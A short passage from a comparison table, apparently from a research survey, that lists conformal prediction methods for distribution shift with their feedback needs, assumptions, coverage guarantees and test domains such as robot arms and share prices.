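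| Safety margin (Rahaman and colleagues) | None if the distance is known, otherwise some | The change is no larger than the chosen distance | Target coverage for every distribution within that distance | Simulated vehicle |
| Broader data (Dong and colleagues) | None | Errors in calibration are as large as those in use | None | Waypoints on stairs |
| Adaptive updating (Gibbs and Candès) | One for every task | None about the tasks | Long-run average only | Share prices |
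| Occasional feedback (*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*) | A random share of tasks | The chance of an answer is known and unrelated to mistakes | Long-run average only, subject to chance in the timing of answers | Share prices, electricity and robot arms |
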